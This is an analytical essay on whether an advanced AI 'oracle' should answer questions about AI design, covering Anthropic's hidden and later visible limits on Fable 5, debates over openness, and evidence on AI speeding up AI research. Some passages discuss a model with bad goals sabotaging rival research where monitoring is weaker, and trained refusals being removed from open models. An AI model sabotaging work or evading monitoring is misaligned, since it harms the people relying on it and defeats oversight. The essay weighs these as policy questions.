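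Early prototypes of the limits made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly. Its behaviour resembled "answer thrashing", a pattern of apparent distress that Anthropic had described in an earlier model. The developers then tracked signs of distress in the model's writing and internal activity. They found that with the released version of the limits, the model showed no more apparent distress than it did without them.

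The other concern was that the limits might go against the model's own preferences. Anthropic gave Claude models internal documents about the plan and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised several objections, and the company considered the central ones resolved before launch. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 prefers the visible fallback to the hidden limits but still has some concerns.

It is hard to know how much weight to give this, because developers train a model to talk about itself in certain ways. Its stated preferences are therefore weak evidence of what it feels, if it feels anything. The reasoning failures matter whatever the model feels, because they show that interfering with a model's abilities while it works can have unintended side effects. With a fallback, the developers can leave the stronger model alone and pass the question to a different one.

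### What Anthropic restricts now

Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 says the models still block a narrow set of frontier development tasks, such as work on distributed training infrastructure, AI chip design, and the development of kernels, small programs that carry out a chip's calculations. Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Refusals and fallback*, says each refusal includes the policy area that triggered it. *Claude API — Refusals and Fallback* (2026), spokes-wiki's outside notes on that documentation, lists "frontier_llm" among the areas and warns that harmless work can trigger a refusal.

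Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology as the difference between the public model and the restricted one. That description does not settle whether Fable 5.2 also limits help with frontier development.

The limit on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 covers only part of AI design. Customers can presumably still ask about most scaffolds, small experimental models and ways to choose data. One of Fable 5's launch tests, FrontierSWE, has 17 engineering problems that take many hours, including the design of new training optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters). Fable 5 had the best average rank of the models tested, 2.12, compared with 3.26 for Opus 4.8. The result shows that customers could use the model for at least some questions about AI design, though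 the average covers many kinds of problem and doesn't show how well Fable 5 did on the optimisers.

A fallback also withholds less than a refusal, because the older model answers the question as well as it can. One of Anthropic's tests measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. Mythos 5 made it about 70 times as fast on average, and Opus 4.8 about 33 times, partly because Opus 4.8 usually stopped after a single round of follow-up improvements. A customer who falls back to Opus 4.8 would therefore lose a good deal of help on a task like this but would still get plenty.

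In the apps, flagged requests go to the most recent Opus model, so the fallback improves whenever Anthropic releases a better Opus model, unless the new one has a similar limit. For questions about AI design, the policy may therefore work more like a delay than a ban, with other developers getting roughly the help that Anthropic's best model could give some months earlier.

### The developer that keeps asking

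The central objection is that the rule applies only to outsiders. Goldman quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, who accused Anthropic of choosing "the opposite of the safe path". He said the company was letting itself use the best model for frontier research while hindering anyone else who tried. Howard expected the frontier to keep advancing and the imbalance of power to grow.

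Howard is right that the policy does nothing to slow Anthropic. That matters because the company cited the overall pace of AI development, as well as careless competitors, as a reason for the limits, and its own research adds to that pace.

Defenders of the policy also face a dilemma over how much the model helps. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 falls well short of doubling the pace of its AI progress, so it did not treat the model as crossing its threshold for automated AI research. Yet it considered the same model helpful enough to withhold from competitors. Mowshowitz notices this tension. Both judgements can be true, because a model can be useful to a rival without doubling anyone's pace. But the limits prevent much harm only if the help is large, and in that case Anthropic's own use of the model needs at least as much scrutiny as anyone else's.

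Mowshowitz's main defense of the policy is that Anthropic was never going to give everyone the unrestricted model, so the choice was between Fable 5 with its safeguards and Opus 4.8 alone. He argues that someone who gets Fable 5 most of the time and Opus 4.8 for the rest is better off than someone who always gets Opus 4.8.

This is a good answer to customers who complain that the product is worse than it should be, but not to Howard, who is concerned with relative position. To use invented figures, if Opus 4.8 makes outside researchers 10% faster and Mythos 5 makes Anthropic's researchers 30% faster, everyone is better off, but Anthropic still pulls ahead.

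Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic has a good commercial reason to stop others from using its product to build competing models, and that its motives are probably mixed. A reader of his post suggested that Anthropic may also want to protect its trade secrets. If it trained Fable 5 on internal documents, the model could reveal secrets that had taken a lot of research to discover.

A company concerned only with profit would refuse to help any rival, but one concerned only with safety would have reason to help rivals whose safeguards were as good as its own. Anthropic's terms forbid anyone, however careful, to develop competing models with Claude. This lends some support to Ball's complaint about monopoly, but it does not prove that the safety concern is insincere, since a company can have both reasons. According to Mowshowitz, Ball later credited Anthropic with correcting its mistake quickly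 and thought the remaining safeguards were crude but basically necessary.

Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, objected that the limits would hinder people who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. The rule on frontier development is not meant for such work, though a team that trains a large model on medical data might need help with distributed training. The biology safeguards are a more serious obstacle. On its help page, Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for professional biology research or drug development.

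Competitors may even benefit from the limits. In its system card, Anthropic considers whether a Claude model with bad goals could undermine research at another AI company. It thinks this is unlikely, but notes that it could not monitor the model there as well as it can internally. If rivals have less reason to use Fable 5 for important research, the model has fewer opportunities to sabotage that research. Mowshowitz sees a tension with the original policy here too, because Anthropic was secretly weakening the model's answers to competitors while guarding against a model that might secretly sabotage their research.

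### Whether one company's restraint makes a difference

A single company can withhold only what others cannot get elsewhere. Suppose its model could make a competitor's methods ten times as efficient, but another company's model, which answers anyone, would make them eight times as efficient. Withholding help then denies the competitor only a further factor of 1.25. If effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year, that delays the competitor by ln 1.25 / ln 7.5 years, or about six weeks. Without the other model, the delay would be 1.14 years.

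The case for trusted access is stronger for an oracle than for today's products, at least while only one organisation has an oracle. Once several do, restricting access would work only if they all refused the same people, because anyone turned away by one could go to the least strict.

### Choosing whom to trust

If an oracle's operators trust only themselves, they have a conflict of interest. They could instead let other developers qualify, much as Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to organisations that pass its verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Mowshowitz mentions a list of approved users as one possible replacement for the hidden limits on frontier development.

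The operators would need an admission standard that others could check. In its February report, Anthropic proposed a standard for companies whose models could help people make known biological or chemical weapons. Under this standard, a company should make a strong case that neither the use nor the theft of its models will make a catastrophe significantly more likely. This will probably require precautions against theft and restrictions that are hard to get round. Operators could adapt the standard for answers about AI design by asking a developer to show how it tests its models, who can stop a release, and how well it protects what it learns. An outside body could judge the evidence, so that the oracle's owner would not decide which of its competitors to help.

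Each developer added to the list would also create another way for answers to leak. Anthropic watches for leaked passwords and other credentials, particularly at organisations that it has exempted from its biology classifiers, and can limit the damage by cancelling access. Cancelling access would help much less with AI design, because a thief who had already copied a better training method could keep using it. So could an approved developer that later became careless, or an employee who left to start a company.

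## The view that answers about AI design should be open to everyone

People who favour openness would let anyone ask an oracle about AI design and read its answers, because they do not trust a small group to decide which developers are careful enough to receive them. The operators could publish each answer, or release the oracle itself as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

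The best-known advocates have argued about today's models, and some want more openness than others. Jeremy Howard, in a thread that Willison (2026) reproduced, wants to open up recursive self-improvement as much as possible. In *Hugging Face’s CEO on Open Source AI* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), Clément Delangue, whose company runs a platform for sharing models, calls for competition instead of consolidation. Nathan Lambert accepts that Anthropic may restrict its own products, but he argues in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, that an open ecosystem would be far safer. Dean Ball wants open models to exist as a safeguard, though he thinks the world would be bleak if all models were cheap commodities.

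### Concentration of power

Ball expects people to depend on advanced AI in daily life, including when they speak and argue in public. He thinks governments will have good security reasons to control it, but also bad reasons, because citizens could use AI to challenge those in power. In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, a conversation with Lambert, he calls open-weight models "the insurance policy" in this conflict. The two spoke during a dispute in which the US Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Ball said people in other countries fear an American president might switch off public services that run on closed American models.

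Lambert expects governments to want powerful AI to be either under their own control or open to everyone, and doubts that one private company could keep control of it. A laboratory that keeps an oracle's answers to itself may therefore lose control of them.

Others object to the laboratory having control at all. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, warns of a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do leading work only by joining one of a few secretive companies. He thinks the deeper problem with the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 was Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its to make. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) adds that if a model speeds up AI research, withholding its help makes it harder for anyone else to catch up. A lead in AI design is unusual because the laboratory that holds it can use it to get further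 ahead.

Howard suggested that, to slow down recursive self-improvement, the laboratory with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier research, and everyone else should have access to it. He argued that the frontier then could not advance, by definition. But the second-best laboratory could advance it by using the model to build a better one. The two laboratories would then swap roles and could keep overtaking each other. The rule would keep them close in capability, which prevents a monopoly but leaves each with little time for testing. Howard would probably not mind the faster progress, since he does not want a slowdown.

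Openness also equalises power only partly, because some organisations have far more resources than others. Suppose a company has 1,000 times as much computing power as a university, and an oracle finds a method that is ten times as efficient. If the company keeps the method to itself, its effective compute becomes 10,000 times the university's. If everyone gets the method, the ratio stays at 1,000, so publication prevents the gap from widening but does not narrow it. Lambert makes a similar point about open models. He guesses that a very large one might cost $100,000 a day to run, and says that its users would also need the expertise to build a working system around it.

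### Research by outsiders

Lambert considers researchers outside the leading AI companies a crucial safety mechanism. They can test claims that a company doesn't want to test, but they need good tools to keep up. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that nearly everyone in technical safety research relies heavily on AI to write code. Much of this research, such as changing a model's training to make it safer, is close to frontier development. Its author asked many friends in the field whether the safeguards would affect their research, and almost none could tell.

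Making the limits visible removed the uncertainty, but the limits still got in the way. One reader of the post reported that Fable 5 had handed over to the older Opus model during an analysis of possibly incorrect mathematics in a published machine learning paper, which is the kind of checking outside researchers are supposed to do.

Operators could give these researchers access without giving it to everyone. A few hundred approved researchers could examine an oracle's answers under confidentiality rules. This would meet most of the need, but the operators would be choosing their own examiners. They might turn away a hostile critic, and they would have no way to recognise an unknown student who was about to find an important flaw. An independent body could choose the researchers instead, but this would do more to keep critics from being excluded than to identify such students.

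### Finding mistakes

Konwinski writes that "safety is error correction" and argues that medicine, aviation and engineering became safer because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and discover mistakes. Misuse becomes more likely when more developers get an answer, but when more people read the oracle's design, someone is also more likely to find a hidden flaw in it.

Stanford HAI's *Open-weight models aren't enough* distinguishes between running a model, which open weights allow, and trusting and improving it, which requires openness about how people made it. An oracle's operators would similarly have to publish the evidence and reasoning behind a design, as well as the design itself, for readers to trust and improve it.

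However, the aviation industry can learn from crashes because each one leaves the rest of the world intact. If the first serious mistake with a new kind of agent could be catastrophic, people would have to find the flaw before anyone built the agent, since finding it later would not recall existing copies.

Open correction can even help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a test on the Firefox web browser, whose developers publish security fixes before users receive them in an update. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases. The fixes eventually protected users, but for a short time before each update, attackers could use them to find the security holes. A published correction to an AI design could likewise repair a fault that had kept a dangerous system from working.

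### Safety or self-interest?

A laboratory that withholds answers about AI design makes the world safer if its reasons are correct, but it protects its lead either way. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the policy alone whether the motive is safety or competition. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* repeats a joke from the time of the Fable 5 release: "They didn’t mean pause AI research, they meant pause your AI research".

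Even a short lead is worth a lot of money. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), explains that companies recoup much of the enormous cost of a frontier model in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Ball was objecting to government restrictions on releases, but for the same reason, a company might like a rule that delayed its competitors by a few weeks.

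Lambert's evidence was that Anthropic at first hid its limits on frontier AI but not those on hacking and biology. He wrote that the policy would have been much easier to support if all the safeguards had taken the same form. He welcomed that change when Anthropic made it, but said it did not fully restore trust. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* proposes that companies describe what they train their models to do and also give the public guarantees about how the models behave in use. Such guarantees would help against secret sabotage, but a company can still profit from refusals that are honest and visible.

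Advocates of openness have commercial interests too. Artzi points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that Nvidia, which sells AI chips, benefits when many customers train models and none is large enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face makes its money from the sharing of models and data. If a commercial motive discredited an argument, it would discredit the arguments on both sides. It seems better to judge a restriction on an oracle by whether it works.

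### The least careful developer

The most serious objection to openness is that a published answer reaches every developer, including the least careful. Open models already show that capability can spread without safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only a few months behind leading American models on hacking and biology. It refused none of the offensive hacking and risky biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Even if Z.ai had trained the model to refuse, anyone who downloaded it could have tried to train the refusals away.

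Concentration of power is a serious harm, but people can sometimes undo it through elections, courts or competition. They may have no such remedy for a catastrophe caused by an AI agent. This favours withholding the answers, provided that doing so keeps careless developers from getting them. Many supporters of openness think these developers would soon get them anyway.

### How long could an answer stay exclusive?

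Open-weight models give a rough idea of what open access would be like, because anyone may use them for any purpose. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open models take to reach scores that closed models reached earlier. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

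The gap is wider in some subjects. In October, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. None of these figures measures skill at AI design.

Suppose that an oracle's answers make methods *h* times as efficient each year, that effective compute grows *g*-fold a year in all, and that other developers get each answer *L* years late. Their methods are then worse by a factor of *h*<sup>*L*</sup>, so they build the agent later by

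delay = *L* · ln *h* / ln *g*

With *h* = 3 and computing power growing 2.5-fold a year, *g* is 7.5. A three-month gap delays the agent by about seven weeks, and one of six and a half months delays it by about 15 weeks. The delay is shorter than the gap because the other developers' computing power keeps growing while they wait.

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agrees with Western security agencies that nobody can now confine AI's hacking abilities to well-meaning people. Restrictions may also help other countries catch up sooner. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* argues that limits on access give other countries a reason to build alternatives, as when China sped up its efforts to make chips after the United States restricted its access to them.

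But a few weeks can be valuable. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI warns that the shrinking gap leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. Seven weeks might be long enough to repair a known weakness in important software, but it would not be long enough to pass a law or solve a hard problem in safety research. If present gaps are a good guide, withholding answers is worthwhile mainly when someone already has a plan for the extra time.

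### The gap in unreleased models

The figures above compare models that the public can use. An answer about AI design might come from a model that a company keeps to itself, and there are several reasons to think open models are further behind these private models.

Companies often finish a model well before they release it. The Memo's *Public access delays to intelligence & the Claude Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports a 105-day delay for Fable 5, from February 24 to June 9. If the closed model that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched had the same delay, the open model would have come 198 days after the closed one was finished, more than twice the published gap.

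Competitors can also learn from a released model by training on its outputs. Lambert suspects that the written reasoning of leading models is especially useful for this. Competitors cannot do this with a model they have never been able to query, so one reason the gap stays short for public models does not apply to private ones.

Tests can also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months when the test data were public, but by eight to ten months when the data were private. The gap may be smaller on public tests because developers tune their models to them.

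Finally, a company can use its best model to build the next one. In their conversation, Ball and Lambert both expected the gap to widen because closed laboratories have more computing power, data and talent. Ball also cited the laboratories' internal use of AI. Yet Lambert was puzzled that American companies spent perhaps ten times as much as Chinese ones for only slightly better models. In July 2026, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimated that the gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to 3–5 months. That counts against a rapid widening, but Ball was looking five years ahead, and a public comparison would miss any advantage from models that companies used only internally.

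### An oracle far beyond human researchers

All these gaps are between systems built in broadly similar ways. A superintelligent oracle might find a method that nobody else was close to finding. Suppose the method makes training 1,000 times as efficient. Other developers would need three years to match it if their own methods improved tenfold a year, or more than six years if they improved threefold.

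Withholding the answer would then work much better, and so would a monopoly. Whoever had the answer could use those years to build systems that nobody could rival. Ball imagines companies whose models design their own chips, data centres and successors, and says no open developer could ever catch up with them. In that case, his insurance policy would fail when people most needed it.

Publication would also become more dangerous. A thousandfold improvement might be enough to make a dangerous agent feasible, so that every developer with a large data centre could start building one immediately. Outside readers might not understand the method well enough to find its flaws in time. With an improvement this large, neither one company's secrecy nor full publication looks safe.

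Several countries could instead hold the answers jointly. Ball says the AI researcher Yann LeCun expects a global consortium to build advanced AI because no single country will be able to own it. Ball thinks a consortium would probably be bad for the world, and he and Lambert agree that it would produce worse AI. Worse AI would be less of a drawback for people who worry that AI is improving too fast.

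## How much AI help speeds up AI research

A single better method makes the unrestricted agent arrive sooner by a fixed amount of time. Answers that speed up research itself save more time the further away the agent is. If they double the pace of progress, an agent that was ten years away arrives in five. The danger of asking an oracle about AI design therefore depends on how much a lack of good answers is slowing AI research.

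Researchers do much more than think of ideas. They also write code, wait for chips, run experiments and work out what the results mean. If ideas take a share *p* of research time, and an oracle makes that part *s* times as fast, research as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

This is Amdahl's law, which says that the gain from speeding up one part of a task is limited by the time the other parts take. Suppose a project takes ten weeks and the researchers spend three of them on ideas, so *p* = 0.3. If an oracle supplies the ideas instantly, the project still takes seven weeks, which is a 1.43-fold gain. If ideas took eight of the ten weeks, the gain would be 5-fold. Beyond a certain point, making the oracle faster hardly helps. At *p* = 0.3, an oracle only ten times as fast as people already gives a 1.37-fold gain.

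The share *p* is hard to measure, because people think while they code and while they wait for results. It also varies between laboratories. A laboratory with few chips spends longer waiting for experiments and so gains less from quick answers.

### Better ideas need fewer experiments

An oracle could speed up research beyond this limit if its ideas were better, not just faster, because researchers would have to test fewer of them for each success. Suppose an idea takes three days to think up and seven days to test, and 1 idea in 20 works. Researchers then need 200 days on average for each success. The table shows what happens if an oracle supplies the ideas instantly.

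| Who supplies the ideas | Share of ideas that work | Days per success | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 in 20 | 200 | 1 |
| Oracle | 1 in 20 | 140 | 1.4 |
| Oracle | 1 in 5 | 35 | 5.7 |
| Oracle | All | 7 | 29 |

An oracle could also find bigger improvements. It takes about 24 improvements of 10% each to make methods ten times as efficient. If an oracle found a single tenfold improvement, researchers could skip all 24, along with the failed experiments in between.

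Whether an oracle could do this depends on how well it can predict the results of experiments that nobody has run. A training run is a very long calculation. The program and the data determine its result, but the only sure way to get that result is to do the calculation. An oracle with a good theory of how neural networks learn could rule out most bad ideas without testing them, much as an engineer can work out that a bridge would fall down before anyone builds it. An oracle without such a theory could only guess, though it would guess faster than people do.

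### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough measurement of AI's effect on AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, staff and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees.

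Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that most of the METR team concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as a right answer.

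The public evidence is a graph of Anthropic's models on a single scale of capability, which combines the results of many tests. The scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that other assumptions about the tests' difficulty give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

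When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other developers may tune their models to the tests more than Anthropic does.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. It thought factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. But METR guessed that by October 2026 AI help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI help alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure.

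Readers cannot check the 80% because METR had to leave out its reasons. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy on scaling, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

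An oracle's operators would have the same reason as Anthropic to withhold an answer about AI design. Competitors could presumably learn from a list of which methods had improved most and what was still slowing the company down. Withholding this information also keeps outsiders from seeing the best evidence of how much such answers matter.

METR took no payment from Anthropic and kept control of its conclusions. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticised redactions.

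### Other explanations for the doubling

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through a problem in writing before they answer. AI agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. Anthropic's models sped up in a very similar way, but not until late 2025. If AI help had caused a second acceleration, one might expect the leading models to be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company sped up only once. Anthropic may therefore have got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year after OpenAI.

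This fits METR's view that something other than AI help started the acceleration. It fits less well with METR's judgement that AI help now accounts for most of the acceleration, but METR's reasons for that judgement are redacted. Both could be right if better training raised the pace in 2025 and AI help has since kept it from falling back.

The shape of the graph is also open to dispute. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI redraw it in several ways, and found that the data matched quite well with a one-time jump at Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. A jump from training a larger model would be weak evidence about the effect of AI help, but the faster progress afterwards might be a result of that help.

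The 2024 and 2025 accelerations may also be narrower than they seem. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures. The fourth gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on working under such limits. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that models have improved most at tasks a computer can mark automatically because developers train them on such tasks. If so, a doubling in the pace of progress on tests doesn't necessarily mean that progress towards an agent that can handle open-ended work has also doubled in pace.

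### What the developers measured themselves

Anthropic's earlier evidence was much weaker. In February 2026 it judged the risk from models that automate research to be very low, relying partly on a survey of staff who used Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because it had few participants, coarse answer options and poorly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Most importantly for an oracle, Anthropic had considered full automation of research but overlooked how much AI could speed up research before then. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence showed that the model could not automate research in key fields.

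Test scores were not much clearer. In the spring, Anthropic calculated how much its progress had sped up by the time of a model called Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports a speedup of 1.86 times if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times if it began with Opus 4.6. A later start leaves fewer models in the trend, so one exceptional model affects it more. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought that AI help was real but probably too small to explain Mythos Preview. Only one of 18 researchers surveyed internally about the model thought it could already replace an entry-level research scientist.

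Anthropic's system cards for Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in September found no sustained doubling of the company's pace. Brinsa reports that the company's public Risk Report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2x. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered a speed-up above 2x plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97x from one of the leading indicators in the private version. A reader of the public report could easily have imagined a much lower figure.

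The published estimates then rose quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported a speed-up of 1.5x or more. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. Part of the rise came from including models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic uses its newest models internally before outsiders can measure them, so estimates based on public models will usually be out of date.

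Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of Google DeepMind's AI research as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's own index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

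Yet in an interview that The News International reported on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The two statements are compatible if progress would otherwise have slowed. Easy improvements run out, and a laboratory that gets a great deal of help from AI might need all of it just to keep its old pace. AI may also have become more useful in the weeks between the statements, or an interview may call for less caution than a safety report. A steady trend therefore doesn't prove that AI help is unimportant, and a faster trend could have causes other than AI help.

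### How much faster the researchers must be

One might expect a doubled pace to require researchers who work twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that they must be working roughly ten times as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from growth in computing power as well as from better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. If methods normally supply half of all progress, they must improve three times as fast. If they supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for other uncertainties.
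2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Researchers therefore have to work 4 to 9 times as fast.
3. At a faster pace, researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, they need even more help to keep going at the same speed, perhaps ten times as much as they would have without AI.

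Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal polls. On average, they said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence, because the staff voted with emoji on a chat service and people are bad at judging their own productivity.

The square-root model in the second step sets no limit on how fast methods can improve, but the bottleneck formula does. Suppose that labour is 12 times as fast and methods improve 2.5 times as fast. The bottleneck formula then implies that labour of all kinds originally took about 65% of research time, and that even infinitely fast labour would make methods improve only 2.9 times as fast, so Anthropic would already have most of the gain. Under the square-root model, much more gain would remain, since labour that was 100 times as fast would make methods improve ten times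 as fast.

Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that METR's findings count against the most extreme view of the bottleneck, that more research labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. The findings do not test the more moderate view that experiments will eventually cap progress at several times today's pace. They also do not test whether important new methods only prove better in larger training runs, as the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM might suggest. If so, even brilliant researchers would have to wait for larger data centres. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck over the next twelve months, but it was not confident about this, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

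### Labour and advice

These figures all measure help from agents, which differs greatly from the help an oracle provides. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. The increase began when Claude started to run code instead of just suggesting it for an engineer to copy, and steepened when models could work alone for longer. Copying suggestions is roughly how people would have to use an oracle.

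One researcher interviewed by METR said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI assistance they tried far more ideas. This suggests that agents helped by reducing the time it took to test an idea. These researchers already had more ideas than they could test, so an oracle that offered more ideas of the same quality would have been little use to them.

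METR published no figures for the separate stages of research, so nobody outside Anthropic can work out how much of the speedup came from advice rather than labour. An invented example shows how the two kinds of help combine. Suppose ideas take 30% of research time, coding 40% and waiting for experiments 30%. Agents that code ten times as fast make research 1.6 times as fast. In a laboratory without agents, an oracle that supplies ideas instantly makes research 1.4 times as fast. But in a laboratory that already has the agents, ideas take up almost half the remaining time, so adding the oracle makes research 1.9 times as fast as it was with the agents alone.

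Answers about AI design are more useful to a developer that also uses agents. This weakens the case that an oracle will be safe because it only gives advice. Even if the oracle's operators refuse to use agents, anyone else who gets the answers could have present-day agents do the coding.

### When people carried out an AI's ideas

The study closest to an oracle's situation is *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) by Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea for a project on language models, from either a human expert or an AI. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the project and wrote a short paper about it. Other experts then scored the papers without knowing whose ideas they were based on.

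In an earlier study by the same team, experts who read only the proposals judged the AI's ideas more novel than those of human researchers. After people carried out the projects, scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, excitement and effectiveness. The AI's ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many of the measures.

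The ideas came from a 2024 model, so the study is weak evidence of how good an AI's ideas are now. It is better evidence of how well people judge such ideas. Experts who read a proposal could not reliably tell whether it would work, and they especially overrated the AI's proposals. An oracle's operators would have the same trouble. They would have to find the good ideas by testing them, which is the part of research that an oracle does not speed up.

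Newer models have also struggled to invent training methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which agents tried to match a recent advance that they had never seen. The advance, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the human researchers' improvement. Owen and Bye answer the question in their title with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

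This covers only one discovery, and people may have failed many times before they made it. The agents also had to produce something as good as a paper that the test's designers had picked because it worked, which is a harder standard than an average week's research. But the agents had an advantage over an oracle, because they could try out an idea and improve it.

Salvaggio describes another 2026 study, which gave agents the research questions from unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The human researchers then graded the agents' work. The agents managed the engineering but did badly at almost everything else. They did not choose sensible hypotheses or decide what evidence would settle a question, and they kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed. These tasks depend largely on judgement, which is what people would want from an oracle, so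 the study suggests that current models contribute more as engineers than as advisers.

### Discoveries that came from testing thousands of candidates

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, shows that AI can nonetheless discover methods that people go on to use. It works in a loop:

1. People supply a program and an automatic way to score it, such as how fast it runs.
2. Language models propose changes to the program.
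3. The system runs each new version and scores it.
4. The best versions become the starting point for the next round.

AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up the large matrix multiplications used to train Google's Gemini models. This made an important part of the calculation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that this part took only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that, which is another example of Amdahl's law. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide.

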